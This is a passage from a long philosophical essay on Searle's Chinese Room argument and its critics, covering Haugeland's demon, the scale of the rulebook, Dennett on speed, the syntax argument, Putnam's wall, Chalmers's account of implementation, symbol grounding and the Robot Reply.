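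This explains well why readers side with the man. But they would side with him for the same reasons if there were no woman, so the explanation makes their reaction less trustworthy without showing that it is wrong.

### The demon in the woman's brain

The philosopher John Haugeland, another of the original commentators, proposed the case in the middle column. A woman's neurons can no longer release neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals from one neuron to the next. A tiny demon in her brain does the job instead. Whenever a neuron would have released its chemicals, he tickles the next neuron to exactly the same effect. He jumps between neurons in trillionths of a second, fast enough to keep up, so her brain carries on as a healthy one would. Haugeland asks whether she still thinks.

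Searle says that she does, because her neurons still have the right causal powers and only need some help. Hofstadter is surprised that Searle listens to the woman this time and ignores the demon, who might well protest that she is a puppet and that he causes everything she does. Hofstadter matches her synapses (the junctions between neurons) to the bits of paper in the Chinese Room, the layout of her brain to the program, and the tickling to the writing of Chinese symbols. He concludes that Searle has accepted the Systems Reply without noticing.

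Searle denied this in April 1982, when he reviewed *The Mind's I* in The New York Review of Books. He wrote that if the demon fully restores the powers of the woman's brain, then obviously she understands Chinese, but she does so because of the specific powers of a human brain. Defenders of the Systems Reply, by contrast, say that a system made of any substance could understand. Searle's two verdicts are consistent. Hofstadter's parallel is also looser than he suggests, since the demon only passes signals between neurons that still combine them, while Searle's operator carries out every step.

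Even so, Searle's verdict weakens his own argument. The demon delivers every signal in the woman's brain without knowing any Chinese, yet she understands Chinese. So a process can produce understanding even when whoever keeps it going understands none of the Chinese. Copeland made the same point with his company that sells pyjamas, but Searle could answer that understanding is not like selling pyjamas. He can't give that answer here, because the example is about understanding and the verdict is his own. To treat the room differently, he must appeal to the difference between neurons and paper, and the operator's ignorance is not evidence about that difference. The room argument therefore fails as a self-contained proof, though Searle may have other reasons for thinking that paper lacks what neurons have.

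Hofstadter then enlarges the woman's brain to the size of the Earth and replaces the tiny demon with a man who walks from synapse to synapse at an ordinary pace. He does not guess what Searle would say. If the neurons keep their powers at that size, Searle should say that she still understands, only very slowly. But a planet-sized mind that depends on a walking man is at least as hard to believe in as the Systems Reply. Searle could object that neurons that large would not keep their powers, and he might be right about the physics. But his objection would then rest on causal powers again, and the strangeness of the scene would be irrelevant.

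Searle also changes the settings. In his review he imagines a program that simulates thirst, running on millions of old beer cans that levers and windmills bang together. Each bang corresponds to the firing of a neuron, and at the end a can pops up with "I am thirsty" written on it. He asks whether anyone supposes the contraption is literally thirsty. The example works partly because beer cans and windmills are funny. Apart from the comedy, it only changes the system's material, a change Searle considers decisive and Hofstadter considers irrelevant. Neither thinks that size, speed or the nature of the demon matters in principle to whether a system has a mind, although Dennett came to disagree about speed.

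### How much work the man would have to do

Hofstadter also accuses Searle of a conjuring trick. Working through an AI program of 1980 by hand would take days, weeks or months and be terribly boring. Hofstadter says Searle starts with a program of that kind and then replaces it with one that passes the Turing test, without mentioning the change. That isn't quite fair, because Searle does mention the improvement, but only in half a sentence, as though it took just a little more practice.

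A modern language model illustrates the difference. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and uses all of them to produce each token, a word or piece of a word. As a rule of thumb, each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition, or about 200 billion arithmetic steps per token. A man doing one step a second without sleeping would take over 6,000 years to produce one token. An answer of a hundred tokens would take him over 600,000 years, far longer than the century Hofstadter allowed. At a thousand parameters to a page, the rulebook would fill 100 million pages, in line with Hofstadter's guess of millions or even billions.

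Hofstadter believes that a reader who kept these quantities in mind would see that nearly all the understanding must lie in the symbols on paper, and practically none in the man. He also thinks the man would learn no Chinese along the way, and he compares the case to one computer emulating another so exactly that users can't tell which machine they have. The emulating machine and the emulated one normally stay sealed off from each other, and Hofstadter thinks the same is true of the man and the simulated woman. Learning a second language, by contrast, changes the workings underneath a person's English rather than adding a set of rules on top, until the person hears meanings where they used to hear sounds. Hofstadter doubts that anyone could speak Chinese well by thinking in English and applying last-minute rules for moving the mouth.

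If this is right, the man would be equally ignorant whether or not the woman understood, so his ignorance is no evidence about her. But it does not follow that the understanding is in the paper. The only reason Hofstadter gives for that is the quality of the answers, so on this point he is open to Searle's charge of begging the question.

### The slips of paper

Much of the argument between Searle and his two critics was about a misquotation. The Reflections quoted Searle as casually describing the contents of the room as "a few slips of paper", and offered this as a sign that he did not appreciate the size of the program. Searle protested in The New York Review of Books that Hofstadter and Dennett had fabricated the phrase, repeated it five times and based their argument on it, although he had said the opposite.

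Searle was right about the wording. In his 1980 paper he ridicules the idea that a man together with "bits of paper" could understand Chinese, and he does not mention a few slips. In June 1982 The New York Review of Books printed a letter in which Dennett apologised for an inadvertent error and promised to correct it, adding that no other word of the Reflections would need to change. A later printing has "bits of paper" but keeps the complaint about Searle's "offhand comment".

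Searle maintained that the misquotation mattered, because his own statement of the Systems Reply made clear that the program would cover a very large number of bits of paper. The ledger, scratch paper and banks of symbols in that statement are more than a few slips, but they hardly suggest 100 million pages. The misquotation was careless and made Searle look sillier than he was, but the complaint about scale does not depend on it.

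In his letter, Dennett suggested a fairer description of the system: a person together with the Library of Congress and its staff. It is less obvious that such a system could do only what its members can do. Dennett had also written in 1980 that he understands English but his brain does not. Searle answered that this was as implausible as insisting that Dennett digests pizza but his stomach does not. Dennett replied in the letter that the example depends on the verb. A stomach may digest pizza, but it does not enjoy it, and looking for the part of a person that enjoys it is a waste of time.

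Searle replied that he had never denied that a large system can have properties its parts lack. He objected that neither the man nor the system has any way to attach meaning to the symbols, even if the system is as big as the Library of Congress. In his review he had also agreed that no normal human being could memorise the program, but called this irrelevant because syntax alone does not produce semantics.

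Searle is right that practical impossibility is no objection in itself. Turing's abstract machine has unlimited paper, and believers in strong AI have especially little reason to object to someone carrying out a program by hand in principle. The scale of the task doesn't weaken his claim about the man either, since after 6,000 years of multiplication the man would presumably know no more Chinese than when he started.

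Searle's reply is right that the size of the system is irrelevant if syntax can never give rise to semantics. But the room was supposed to help persuade people of that principle. Someone who says the room persuades only because readers picture it on the wrong scale is questioning the evidence for the principle, so Searle needs to give another reason to believe it instead of repeating it.

### What the rulebook contains

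Searle says his conclusion holds for any program, but readers have to picture a particular one, and his examples suggest a poor one. His rules for matching squiggles with squoggles sound like a phrase book, in which the man finds the question and copies the answer next to it.

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a conversation machine that works this way. It stores a suitable reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length, and passes a Turing test of that length by looking up what to say next. Few people would say it understands, and functionalists don't have to, because all it does between the question and the answer is search.

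Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, argues that the man in the room cannot be using such a table. A questioner might ask him, in Chinese, to multiply any two numbers. There are infinitely many pairs of numbers and only finitely many pages in the rulebook, so it must contain a method of multiplication and not a list of answers. Strictly, this proves less than it seems to, because no questioner lives long enough to ask about numbers of every length. Choi's second argument avoids this problem. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, possible conversations of 100 words, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if we left out the nonsense and only a hundred words could sensibly come next at each point, there would still be 10²⁰⁰ conversations to store.

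The man must therefore be following a program that computes its answers. It would have to keep track of what the questioner has said, draw inferences and combine pieces of knowledge in ways that its programmers never listed. Readers who pictured a phrase book were right that it understands nothing, but they were judging a program that could not produce the conversation in Searle's story.

Choi goes further and says that the rulebook itself must *know* the subjects it covers. He says a system memorises if its description has to grow as its answers multiply, and knows if a description of fixed length produces an unlimited number of different correct answers. This distinction is clear, and it separates Block's machine from the program Searle needs. But a single page of instructions for long multiplication also counts as knowing by this definition, and a man could follow it without any idea what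 a number is. Searle would call that another Chinese room. The definition marks a real difference between programs, but Searle and his critics disagree about whether that difference amounts to understanding.

### Missing details

Damper thinks the lack of information about the program has spoiled the whole debate. He accuses Searle of "undersupposing", a fallacy identified by the philosopher Roy Sorensen. This happens when the designer of a thought experiment says too little, and the audience argue at cross purposes because they have filled in different details without realising it. Searle does not say how his program works, how it uses general knowledge, or how it would answer someone who asked what the question before last was.

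John Preston, who co-edited a 2002 collection of essays on the room, said the objection that the scenario is unrealistic rests on a misunderstanding. He said it does not matter in principle that the man would have to work at unimaginable speed, and compared the scenario to Einstein's request to imagine riding on the front of a beam of light. Damper replies that Einstein could use physical theory to work out what would follow, whereas philosophers of mind have nothing comparable. He also objects that Searle claims to know what it would be like to be the man, which Damper thinks is as far beyond anyone's experience as being a bat.

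Searle could reply that he left the program unspecified on purpose, because he wants a conclusion about all programs, just as a geometer who proves something about all triangles does not specify their angles. This is a good defence of his claim about the man, who can follow any set of rules by matching shapes. It is easy to see that this would not teach him Chinese. But the defence is poor when applied to the whole system, because whether a system understands may well depend on which program it runs, and a reader who pictures one program, or none in particular, has not considered the rest.

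Part of Damper's complaint is out of date. He wrote in 2004, when nobody knew how to build a program that could pass the Turing test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now describes large language models that write college-level essays and pass professional exams, so a reader can make Searle's story more definite by imagining the man carrying out the steps of one. But missing detail explains only some of the disagreement, because two people who agree on every detail of such a program can still disagree about whether anything in the room understands.

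### Whether a slow mind is a mind

In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett suspects that many people accept Searle's conclusion because they confuse it with a more defensible one. Searle says no program by itself could produce mental states with content, as a brain does. The more defensible conclusion is that no digital computer could be programmed to control quick, intelligent behaviour like a normal person's. Dennett isn't convinced this is true, but thinks it would be foolish to bet against it, because intelligence requires speed.

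Dennett begins with *Flatland*, Edwin Abbott's 1884 fantasy about beings in a two-dimensional world. Someone once objected that such beings could have no brains, because the wiring would have to cross over itself. Dennett replies that signals could take turns at the crossings, as cars do at traffic lights. But this would be slow, and a creature that can't interpret its surroundings in time to fend for itself is not, in practice, intelligent. Similarly, a computer that does one thing at a time can in principle compute whatever a parallel machine can, but it may take too long over tasks such as recognising patterns.

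Electronic computers in general might also be too slow. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski had estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, 100,000 times as many as the parallel computers of the day. If the molecules inside each neuron also process information, the true figure could be far higher, and perhaps only living tissue could work that fast. Dennett admits that this last step is speculative. Another neuroscientist, Rodolfo Llinás, had told him that a neuron could not exploit the speed of its molecules, because their effects spread and grow too slowly.

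The speed that matters here is relative to the outside world. Dennett imagines two machines running the same program, one of them made of beer cans and string and about a million times slower than the other. They compute the same function, but only the fast one could guide a body through the world, so Dennett says we may call it "literally a mind" and deny that the slow one is. If the outside world slowed down enough, the slow machine would do just as well. He restates strong AI as the claim that a suitably programmed computer has a mind provided that it is fast enough to control a body through its senses and limbs.

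The man in Searle's room is far too slow and isn't controlling a body, so he is no counterexample to Dennett's version of strong AI. But this version allows two machines to run the same program when only one of them has a mind. Running the program would then not be sufficient for a mind, as Searle had argued. Dennett avoids this by counting a program as the right one only if it runs at the right speed. That is a reasonable amendment, but Searle can amend his story to match. He had already given the man a super memory and a super intelligence, and could also let him work a trillion times faster and steer a robot. The man would still not understand Chinese. Dennett would have to say that the system did, and that answer does not depend on speed.

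Tim Maudlin, who also defended the possibility of virtual minds, disagreed with Dennett about speed. In 1989 he considered computing systems that run extremely slowly and concluded that slowness does not rule out thinking. Ordinary cases support him, since someone who plays chess by post and takes three days over each move may understand the game very well. Dennett's view also has an odd result. The beer-can machine would have a mind only if its correspondents were patient enough to wait for its replies, even though their patience changes nothing inside it. Dennett has shown that a slow mind would be useless in a fast world, but Searle was asking whether running a program is enough for understanding.

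Speed still affects how people react to the story. It is hard to think of a woman as present in the room when she needs thousands of years to say one word, and much easier if she chats at a normal rate. If Maudlin is right, speed should not affect anyone's verdict, so a reader whose verdict would change with it has reason to distrust that verdict.

### The exchange of 1995

Searle and Dennett returned to the subject in The New York Review of Books in December 1995, after Searle reviewed Dennett's *Consciousness Explained*. Searle had asked why Dennett would not say which of the syntax argument's three premises he rejected. Dennett answered that he had published seven criticisms of the Chinese room, and that *Fast Thinking* had shown in great detail that all three premises were false when read as the argument requires. Searle said that he had just reread the chapter and found no serious attempt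 to attack the premises. He thought Dennett had mistaken a claim about meaning for a claim about consciousness, and had assumed that anything that behaves as if it has mental states must have them.

Both men exaggerated. The chapter does reply to each premise, but in three short paragraphs at the end, and it refers the reader to another chapter for its reasons on two of them. Neither man mentioned speed, which takes up most of the chapter.

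Damper, who describes himself as neutral, concludes that Searle replied to Dennett over the years but never obviously addressed his main criticism. He has some sympathy with Searle, because Dennett never made clear what that criticism was. It might be that the man who memorises the program really does understand Chinese, that someone else in his head does, or that no human being could memorise and run the program. The claim that no one could do it only gives readers a reason to distrust their reaction to the story. Damper's own comparison with learning multiplication tables is about as far as anyone has got in showing that the man himself might understand. The suggestion that someone else understands is the most damaging, because Searle can't rule it out by asking the man, just as he couldn't have found out whether the woman understood by asking Haugeland's demon.

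## Whether a running program is only syntax

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Searle's syntax argument of 1984 as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of semantic content nor sufficient for it.
4. Therefore programs by themselves are neither constitutive of minds nor sufficient for them.

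To see why the argument is valid, suppose running some program did guarantee a mind. Minds have contents, so running the program would also guarantee contents. But if programs are purely formal, the program supplies only syntax. Syntax would then guarantee contents, which the third premise denies. The word "purely" is essential, because if a running program supplied something besides syntax, the contents might come from that. The words "by themselves" matter too, since they allow a computer to have a mind for some reason other than its program.

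Searle uses the room to support the third premise. In his 1990 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he also called that premise a "simple logical truth". If it is one, it doesn't need the room's support. Several critics object to an earlier premise, that programs are purely formal.

### The program on the shelf

The word "program" can mean a text or a running process. Dennett points out that a program lying on a shelf can't cause anything, not even the addition of 2 and 2. If "program" means the text, the premise that programs are purely formal is true, and so is the conclusion, but the conclusion doesn't contradict strong AI, which is a claim about programs running on machines. If "program" means the running process, the conclusion does contradict strong AI, but the premise is no longer obvious, because a running program is a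 machine going through a series of electrical states, each of which causes the next. The argument is fallacious if it switches from the first meaning in the premise to the second in the conclusion. Dennett assumes that Searle means running programs throughout, but suspects that some readers find the argument convincing because they confuse the two meanings.

David Chalmers made the same point with a parody, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so implementing a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The conclusion is absurd because, although a recipe is only words, a baker implements it with flour, butter and an oven.

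Searle has a good answer to the parody, though. Unlike a recipe, a program doesn't specify its ingredients. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn wrote that trained pigeons could carry out a computation by pecking, and Ned Block described logic gates that work by cats, mice and cheese. Believers in strong AI welcome such examples because they think the material doesn't matter. But if it doesn't, running the program can guarantee only the properties that the silicon, pigeon and cat versions share, and Searle thinks those are purely formal.

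Searle's critics think a running program is a causal organisation. Dennett describes programming as changing which of an object's states lead to which others, and thinks that such a change is just what could give something a mind. If two identical computers run different text editors, vi on one and emacs on the other, the same key will have different effects on them. Searle discusses this kind of example and insists that a program has no causal powers beyond those of the machine that runs it. He is right about that, but it doesn't follow that the program is purely formal. Loading vi puts one machine into a different physical condition from the other, and anything else that runs vi must have states that lead to one another in the same pattern.

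So the premise is most defensible if it says that a program fixes only a machine's causal organisation. To keep the argument valid, Searle must then also change the third premise to say that causal organisation is not sufficient for mental contents. That may be true, but it isn't a simple logical truth.

Georges Rey found another gap in the argument in 2002. He agrees that one can specify a program without mentioning what its symbols mean, but denies that the symbols therefore have no meaning. Similarly, a geometer can specify a figure as having three straight sides without mentioning angles, but any such figure still has three angles. If "purely formal" means only that the specification leaves meaning out, then whether the right program guarantees meaning is still an open question.

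Dennett also doubts whether a program is purely formal even as a text. In the 1980s, lawyers argued over whether two programs with different code are the same program if they do the same things in the world. If the details of the machine are part of what a program is, the program is not purely formal. Without those details, he says, nothing determines what the code would make any machine do, and it is a pattern of marks "as inert as wallpaper". Searle could avoid the first difficulty by stipulating what he means by "program", but the second is harder to avoid because even the syntax of a line of code depends on some machine or language in which it counts as an instruction.

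### Whether a processor understands its instructions

Margaret Boden and others said that a computer running a program is more than syntax. John Haugeland went further in 2002. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that a processor must in a sense understand the commands it executes, because we can make sense of it as executing a program only if we take it to respond to the commands as meaningful. For instance, an instruction to add two numbers makes the machine add them. On this view, the instruction has a meaning for the machine itself that does not depend on anyone outside it.

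This is a very thin kind of meaning. Turning the dial of a washing machine to "spin" makes the drum spin, but few people would say that the machine understands the dial. Even if Haugeland's claim were true, it wouldn't be enough to defend strong AI. Searle's operator understands his instructions, which are in English, but he can't learn from them which symbol means "hamburger".

Most of Searle's critics don't need Haugeland's claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the operator has to recognise the symbols by their shapes, whereas nothing inside a computer reads anything. Transistors change state, and people choose to describe the changes as operations on 0s and 1s. People could also describe a toaster as a device that rewrites light squares as dark ones, but that wouldn't create a philosophical problem about how syntax produces toast. Perhaps, then, nobody has to explain how syntax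 could produce semantics in a computer, only how causes and effects could.

### The wall that runs Wordstar

By 1990 Searle also thought that people read the syntax into the machine, but he drew a very different conclusion. A computer contains voltages of, say, 4 and 7 volts, and engineers decide which counts as a 0 and which as a 1. Searle contrasts computers with carburettors, which people define by their physical effects, so nobody proposes to make a carburettor out of just any material.

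Searle thinks two things follow. One is that everything is a digital computer under some description. He says the wall behind him is running Wordstar, an early word processor, because some pattern in its molecules' movements has the same structure as the program. If the wall is big enough, it is also running every other program, including any that the brain runs. Strong AI would then imply that the wall has a mind.

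The other consequence, which he considers worse, is that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". People could discover natural objects shaped like chairs, but an object functions as a chair only if somebody uses it or regards it as one. Similarly, Searle says, nobody could discover that an object is a computer, because it is one only if somebody treats its states as symbols. He concludes that the claim that the brain is a digital computer has no clear sense, and so is not even false. In The New York Review of Books he said, more cautiously, only that nobody had yet given it one.

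### A wall as a two-bit counter

In 1988, Hilary Putnam had published a more detailed argument like the one about the wall. An ordinary object responds to light and gravity from its surroundings, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. An observer can therefore label its successive states to match the steps of any machine.

A two-bit counter is simple enough to try this on. It stores two binary digits and cycles through 00, 01, 10 and 11. A reset input returns it to 00 from any state.

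| Counter's state | Next state if no reset arrives | Next state if a reset arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 01 | 00 |
| 01 | 10 | 00 |
| 10 | 11 | 00 |
| 11 | 00 | 00 |

Suppose an observer records the state of a wall once a second for four seconds, and labels the four states 00, 01, 10 and 11. Under these labels the wall has counted from zero to three. A counter with a reset must also return to 00 from any state when reset. To ask whether the wall would have done this after the second state, the observer has to choose something to count as a reset, such as a tap with a hammer. The tap would have jolted the molecules into an arrangement that never occurred in the actual four seconds, so it has no label. Labelling it 00 afterwards would be cheating, because the observer would do the same whatever the wall had done. The counter's table of next states has eight entries, one for each state with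 and without a reset. The wall's history matches only three of them, and only because of how the observer labelled the states. *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn*, a forum post, observes that someone could match a list of consecutive integers to the steps of any machine in the same way.

In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), Chalmers turns this objection into a condition for running a program. For every entry in the table, it must be true that if the object were in that state and received that input, it would go into the right next state, even if this never happens. The steps that do happen must also be reliable, so the wall's move from its first state to its second doesn't count if it happened only because no lorry was passing. Block and Rey made the same reply in 2002. Haugeland added that people or mechanisms must be able to write symbols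 and read them back, which rules out a chance pattern in a wall.

This reply depends on the counter's reset input. Chalmers concedes that almost any object would run any machine that has no inputs, as long as the object has one part that ticks reliably through a series of states and another that, like a dial, stays wherever it is set. A wall with a steady tick in it would be a two-bit counter if the counter had no reset. Chalmers concludes that machines without inputs are too simple to describe a mind, because each can only follow a fixed sequence of states. A videotape of someone's life also goes through the right sequence, but it could not have gone differently if something else had happened.

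Even the reset isn't quite enough. Suppose the wall ticks reliably and each tap leaves a dent that shows when it was made. The observer can then label each state by the number of ticks since the last dent, starting again from 00 after every fourth tick. These labels are fixed in advance and get all eight entries right, although nothing in the wall works like a counter. Chalmers proves a general version of this result and calls it counterintuitive.

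He solves this by requiring the object to have parts that correspond to the parts of the computation. A real counter keeps its two digits in different places. The right-hand digit changes at every step, and the left-hand digit changes only when the right-hand one is 1. The observer must therefore find a separate region of the wall for each digit and show that the regions would follow these rules from any combination of digits. The dented wall fails this requirement because it has only a single record of taps.

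For larger programs the condition is very demanding. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, considers a computation with a thousand parts, each with ten possible values. Each of its 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states must lead to the right successor. He puts the chance that an arbitrary set of physical states would do this at less than one in (10¹⁰⁰⁰) raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The figure is only an illustration, since it treats the steps as independent random draws, but it is hard to see why a wall should meet the condition. The same goes for the stomach that Searle used against the Systems Reply. Chalmers agrees that digestion carries out some computation, but it doesn't follow that a stomach runs a program for answering questions in Chinese.

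Chalmers admits that his definition of running a program still includes some false cases. If every part of an object kept a record of what all the parts had done, the object's states could be labelled to match any computation. With three parts, such an object would grow about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger in a hundred steps, so no wall will ever keep such a record. But Chalmers thinks even such an object shouldn't count, and he doesn't know exactly which further condition would exclude it. His case against the wall is convincing even though he lacks a complete account of what it is to run a program.

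### What remains of Searle's point

Searle had partly anticipated this reply. In the same address he said that a tighter definition of computation, one that required causal relations between a program's states, could probably avoid the result that everything is a computer. He thought this would make no difference, because a state would still be a symbol only if somebody treated it as one.

Searle is right that the counter's digits depend on an observer. If we swap the labels, so that every 0 becomes a 1 and every 1 becomes a 0, the same device goes through 11, 10, 01 and 00. It now counts down instead of up, and its reset sends it to three instead of zero. Nothing inside the device makes one reading correct and the other wrong. But under either reading it has four states in a ring and an input that leads from all of them to the same one, and it had that structure before anyone chose the labels.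 Searle doesn't deny this, since he says that people might discover a pattern of events in his brain with the same structure as vi. He denies only that the pattern should be called "computation" before somebody interprets it.

Rey also objected that symbols need not depend on observers just because physics does not define them. Searle's own examples support Rey, since he says that hearts intrinsically pump blood, although "pump" is not a term of physics either.

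Chalmers accepts that computation depends on observers in a weak sense. One object can run several programs at once, and people choose which of them to talk about, but the object either runs a given program or it doesn't. If two of its programs are each the right kind to produce a mind, Chalmers expects two minds. The philosopher Oron Shagrir argues that such cases undermine the idea that running a program is enough for a mind.

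Philosophers also disagree about why events that never happen should matter. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, gives up the claim that every object runs every program, and argues instead that over a limited time every object goes through the sequence of states that a given program produces on one run. Tim Maudlin already thought in 1989 that blocking an unused connection in a machine could not change its conscious experience. Suppose someone cuts the counter's reset wire during a run in which no reset arrives. Every step happens as before, but the device is no longer a counter with a reset. If having a mind depended on running a program, cutting an unused wire could end a mind. This is a real difficulty for strong AI, but it does not support the claim that the wall is running Wordstar.

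### Restating the syntax argument

Searle's later view requires him to restate his earlier argument. In 1984 he said that computers have syntax but no semantics. If he was right in 1990, they have no syntax of their own either. He says he had mistakenly taken their syntax for granted. The change also affects the comparison between the operator and a computer. The operator consciously follows rules, and this explains what he writes. According to the address, a computer does not literally follow any rules. Searle can say that the computer is even worse off than the operator, but he can no longer say that the two are doing the same thing.

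The later view suggests a new argument:

1. Whether a machine is running a program depends on how people interpret it.
2. Whether something understands does not depend on how people interpret it.
3. So understanding cannot consist in running a program.

This version needs neither the room nor the claim that syntax is insufficient for semantics. Dennett would reject its second premise because he thinks all meaning, even in people, comes from interpretation. Chalmers would reject the first. A believer in strong AI who agrees with Chalmers can even accept Searle's definition of "computation" and say that understanding consists in having the right causal organisation. Searle would then have to show that no such organisation is enough by itself to give a state its content. Philosophers who think that a state gets its content from its causes and effects believe that the right organisation is enough.

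## How symbols could get their meaning

The syntax argument also needs its third premise, that syntax does not suffice for semantics. Searle calls this a simple logical truth, which would mean it holds under any theory of meaning. But some theories imply that it is false, and others imply that it is true but that a computer could still understand.

### Symbols without an interpretation

The best support for the premise comes from logic. To design a formal language, a logician starts with a list of symbols and some rules for turning strings of them into other strings based only on their shapes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the logician has to supply any meanings later and separately. The logician needs a further proof, about both the symbols and their meanings, to show that the rules never lead from a truth to a falsehood.

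Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) contains a very small system of this kind. Its only symbols are `p`, `q` and the hyphen, and it has two rules:

1. Write any row of hyphens, then `p-q`, then the same row again with one more hyphen. The result is a theorem. For instance, `--p-q---` is a theorem.
2. Take any theorem, and add one hyphen to the row between `p` and `q` and one to the end. The result is also a theorem.

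Starting from `--p-q---`, the second rule gives `--p--q----` and then `--p---q-----`. If `p` means "plus" and `q` means "equals", these strings mean that 2 + 1 = 3, 2 + 2 = 4 and 2 + 3 = 5, and every theorem is a correct sum. But Hofstadter points out that every theorem is also true if `p` means "equals" and `q` means "taken from". The last string then means that 2 equals 3 taken from 5, and nothing in the rules makes addition a better reading than subtraction.

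Searle made a similar point about the room in his 1990 *Scientific American* article. A bored operator might decide that the Chinese symbols stand for chess moves, while someone looking through the window takes them for stock market predictions. The rules are the same in each case, so Searle asks which meaning they are supposed to produce.

The example is weaker than it looks, because a long conversation about restaurants would almost certainly be nonsense if read as a game of chess. A rich system allows fewer sensible readings than a tiny one. But Putnam argued in 1981 that even a rich system always allows more than one. Suppose "Paris" names London and "London" names Paris, and "is in France" applies to either city just when the *other* one is in France. "Paris is in France" is still true, because "Paris" now names London, and the other city, Paris, is in France. A swap like this works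 for any collection of objects and doesn't change whether any sentence of the language is true. So relations among sentences can't by themselves settle what a word refers to.

This supports Searle's premise, but it applies to people as well as computers. The sentences in a person's head are also related to one another, and Putnam's swap works on them too. If people can nevertheless refer to Paris, something other than these relations must make that possible, and a computer might have it as well.

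### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In 1990 Harnad compared a computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each symbol the learner looks up is defined only by other symbols, which are defined the same way. An adult who already speaks English might still work out some meanings, as codebreakers do with ancient scripts, by relying on English and on what people usually write about. Harnad therefore also imagined someone who has to learn Chinese as a first language from the dictionary alone. The symbol grounding problem, as he called it, is how a system's symbols can have meanings for the system itself, and not only for the people who use it.

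In Harnad's solution, only some symbols need a direct connection with things, because definitions can extend the connection to the rest. If a machine can pick out horses and stripes with its sensors, and has a symbol for each, it can learn from a definition that a zebra is a horse with stripes and then recognise the first zebra it encounters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Harnad also doubts that a machine could pass the Turing test, even in writing, without drawing on sensory and motor abilities. If he were right, Searle's rulebook could not exist. Fluent models trained mainly on text have since made that doubt harder to defend.

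Harnad's learner certainly couldn't learn Chinese from a dictionary alone, but a dictionary is a poor sample of a language. It leaves out, for example, that people send back burned hamburgers and that lobster costs more than soup. It is much less obvious that someone with a billion pages of ordinary Chinese would also fail.

### A hamburger, a camera and a man

Most English speakers know what "hamburger" refers to because they have seen, cooked or eaten hamburgers, or have heard about them from people who had. The Robot Reply, which Searle heard at Yale, proposes giving a computer similar experience by putting it in a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. The computer's program would control the robot as it looked around, hammered nails, ate and drank. The robot could then learn words much as a child does, by seeing and handling things.

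Searle answers by putting the man in the robot in place of its computer. The man doesn't know that some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, or that some of those he hands out move the robot's limbs. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, he receives the camera's signal as binary digits on a ticker tape and has extra rules for using the digits along with the Chinese characters. When the robot faces a hamburger, the man gets a long row of 0s and 1s, which gives him more work but teaches him nothing about hamburgers.

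Searle is right that the man wouldn't understand, but as with the original room, defenders of the reply never said he would. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of asking the robot in Chinese what it sees. It might answer that it sees an old friend, while the operator, asked the same question in English by telephone, would complain that he sees the same four walls. If the robot destroyed Tokyo, nobody would hold the operator guilty. So if anyone sees a hamburger, it isn't the operator. Searle thinks nobody does, and that the robot only moves as its wiring and program make it move.

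Searle complains that a robot's sensors supply only more symbols, but human senses work similarly. The eye sends the brain electrical pulses, not the objects it sees. Kurzweil turned Searle's argument around in 2002 by pointing out that the brain also manipulates things that are meaningless in themselves, such as concentrations of neurotransmitters. Searle would answer that brains have causal powers that computers lack. That may be true, but then the robot's problem is that it lacks those powers, not that its signals arrive in code.

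Jerry Fodor, one of the main architects of the computational theory of mind, made a narrower objection in his 1980 commentary. He accepted that running the same program as a brain is not enough for having beliefs. But he thought a robot could have beliefs about the world if its states were causally connected to it in the right way, and that a little man in the robot's head is not the right kind of connection. In his view, Searle had tried one unsuitable connection and concluded that none would work. Similarly, suppose a surgeon looks at a clock and then stimulates a blind patient's brain to produce an image of it. The clock has helped to cause the image, but the patient does not see the clock. This does not show that clocks can never cause people to see them.

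Fodor is right about the logic, but he still has to explain why the man spoils the connection. The man passes on every signal as reliably as a chip would, so if a reliable connection with hamburgers is what counts, the robot's symbols should refer to hamburgers even with the man inside. By 1991 Fodor had changed his position to say that when a program is genuinely running, each symbol must directly cause its effect, with no person in between, so the operator isn't running the program. Searle replied that of the "zillions of criticisms" he had received, this was perhaps the most desperate. Searle has the stronger case here, because the clerks in Turing's comparison followed their rules deliberately and still did the calculations.

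### How much the Robot Reply gives away

Searle also says that the Robot Reply "tacitly concedes" his point. If a computer needs a camera and arms before it can understand, then understanding is not solely a matter of manipulating formal symbols. In *The Mechanical Mind* (1995), Tim Crane, a philosopher sympathetic to the reply, thought that the symbols might begin to have meaning once the outside world could affect the room. He also thought that a man who took his memorised rules out among Chinese people would soon realise what the symbols meant. But he agreed with Searle that anyone who says this has given up the idea that thinking is simply symbol manipulation.

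Whether the Robot Reply conflicts with strong AI depends on what counts as a program's input. At one point in the 1980 paper, Searle describes strong AI as the view that running a formal program "with the right input and output" is enough for intentionality. Suppose two machines run the same program on the same row of digits. One gets the digits from a camera pointed at a hamburger in a restaurant, and the other gets them by chance from a random number generator. If the input is the digits, strong AI implies the same thing about both machines, whereas the Robot Reply implies that only the first is thinking about a hamburger. If the input is the light from the hamburger, the machines have different inputs, and strong AI doesn't imply that they think alike. Searle meant the digits, because he defines a program by its formal steps alone. On his definition, the reply does concede his narrow point.

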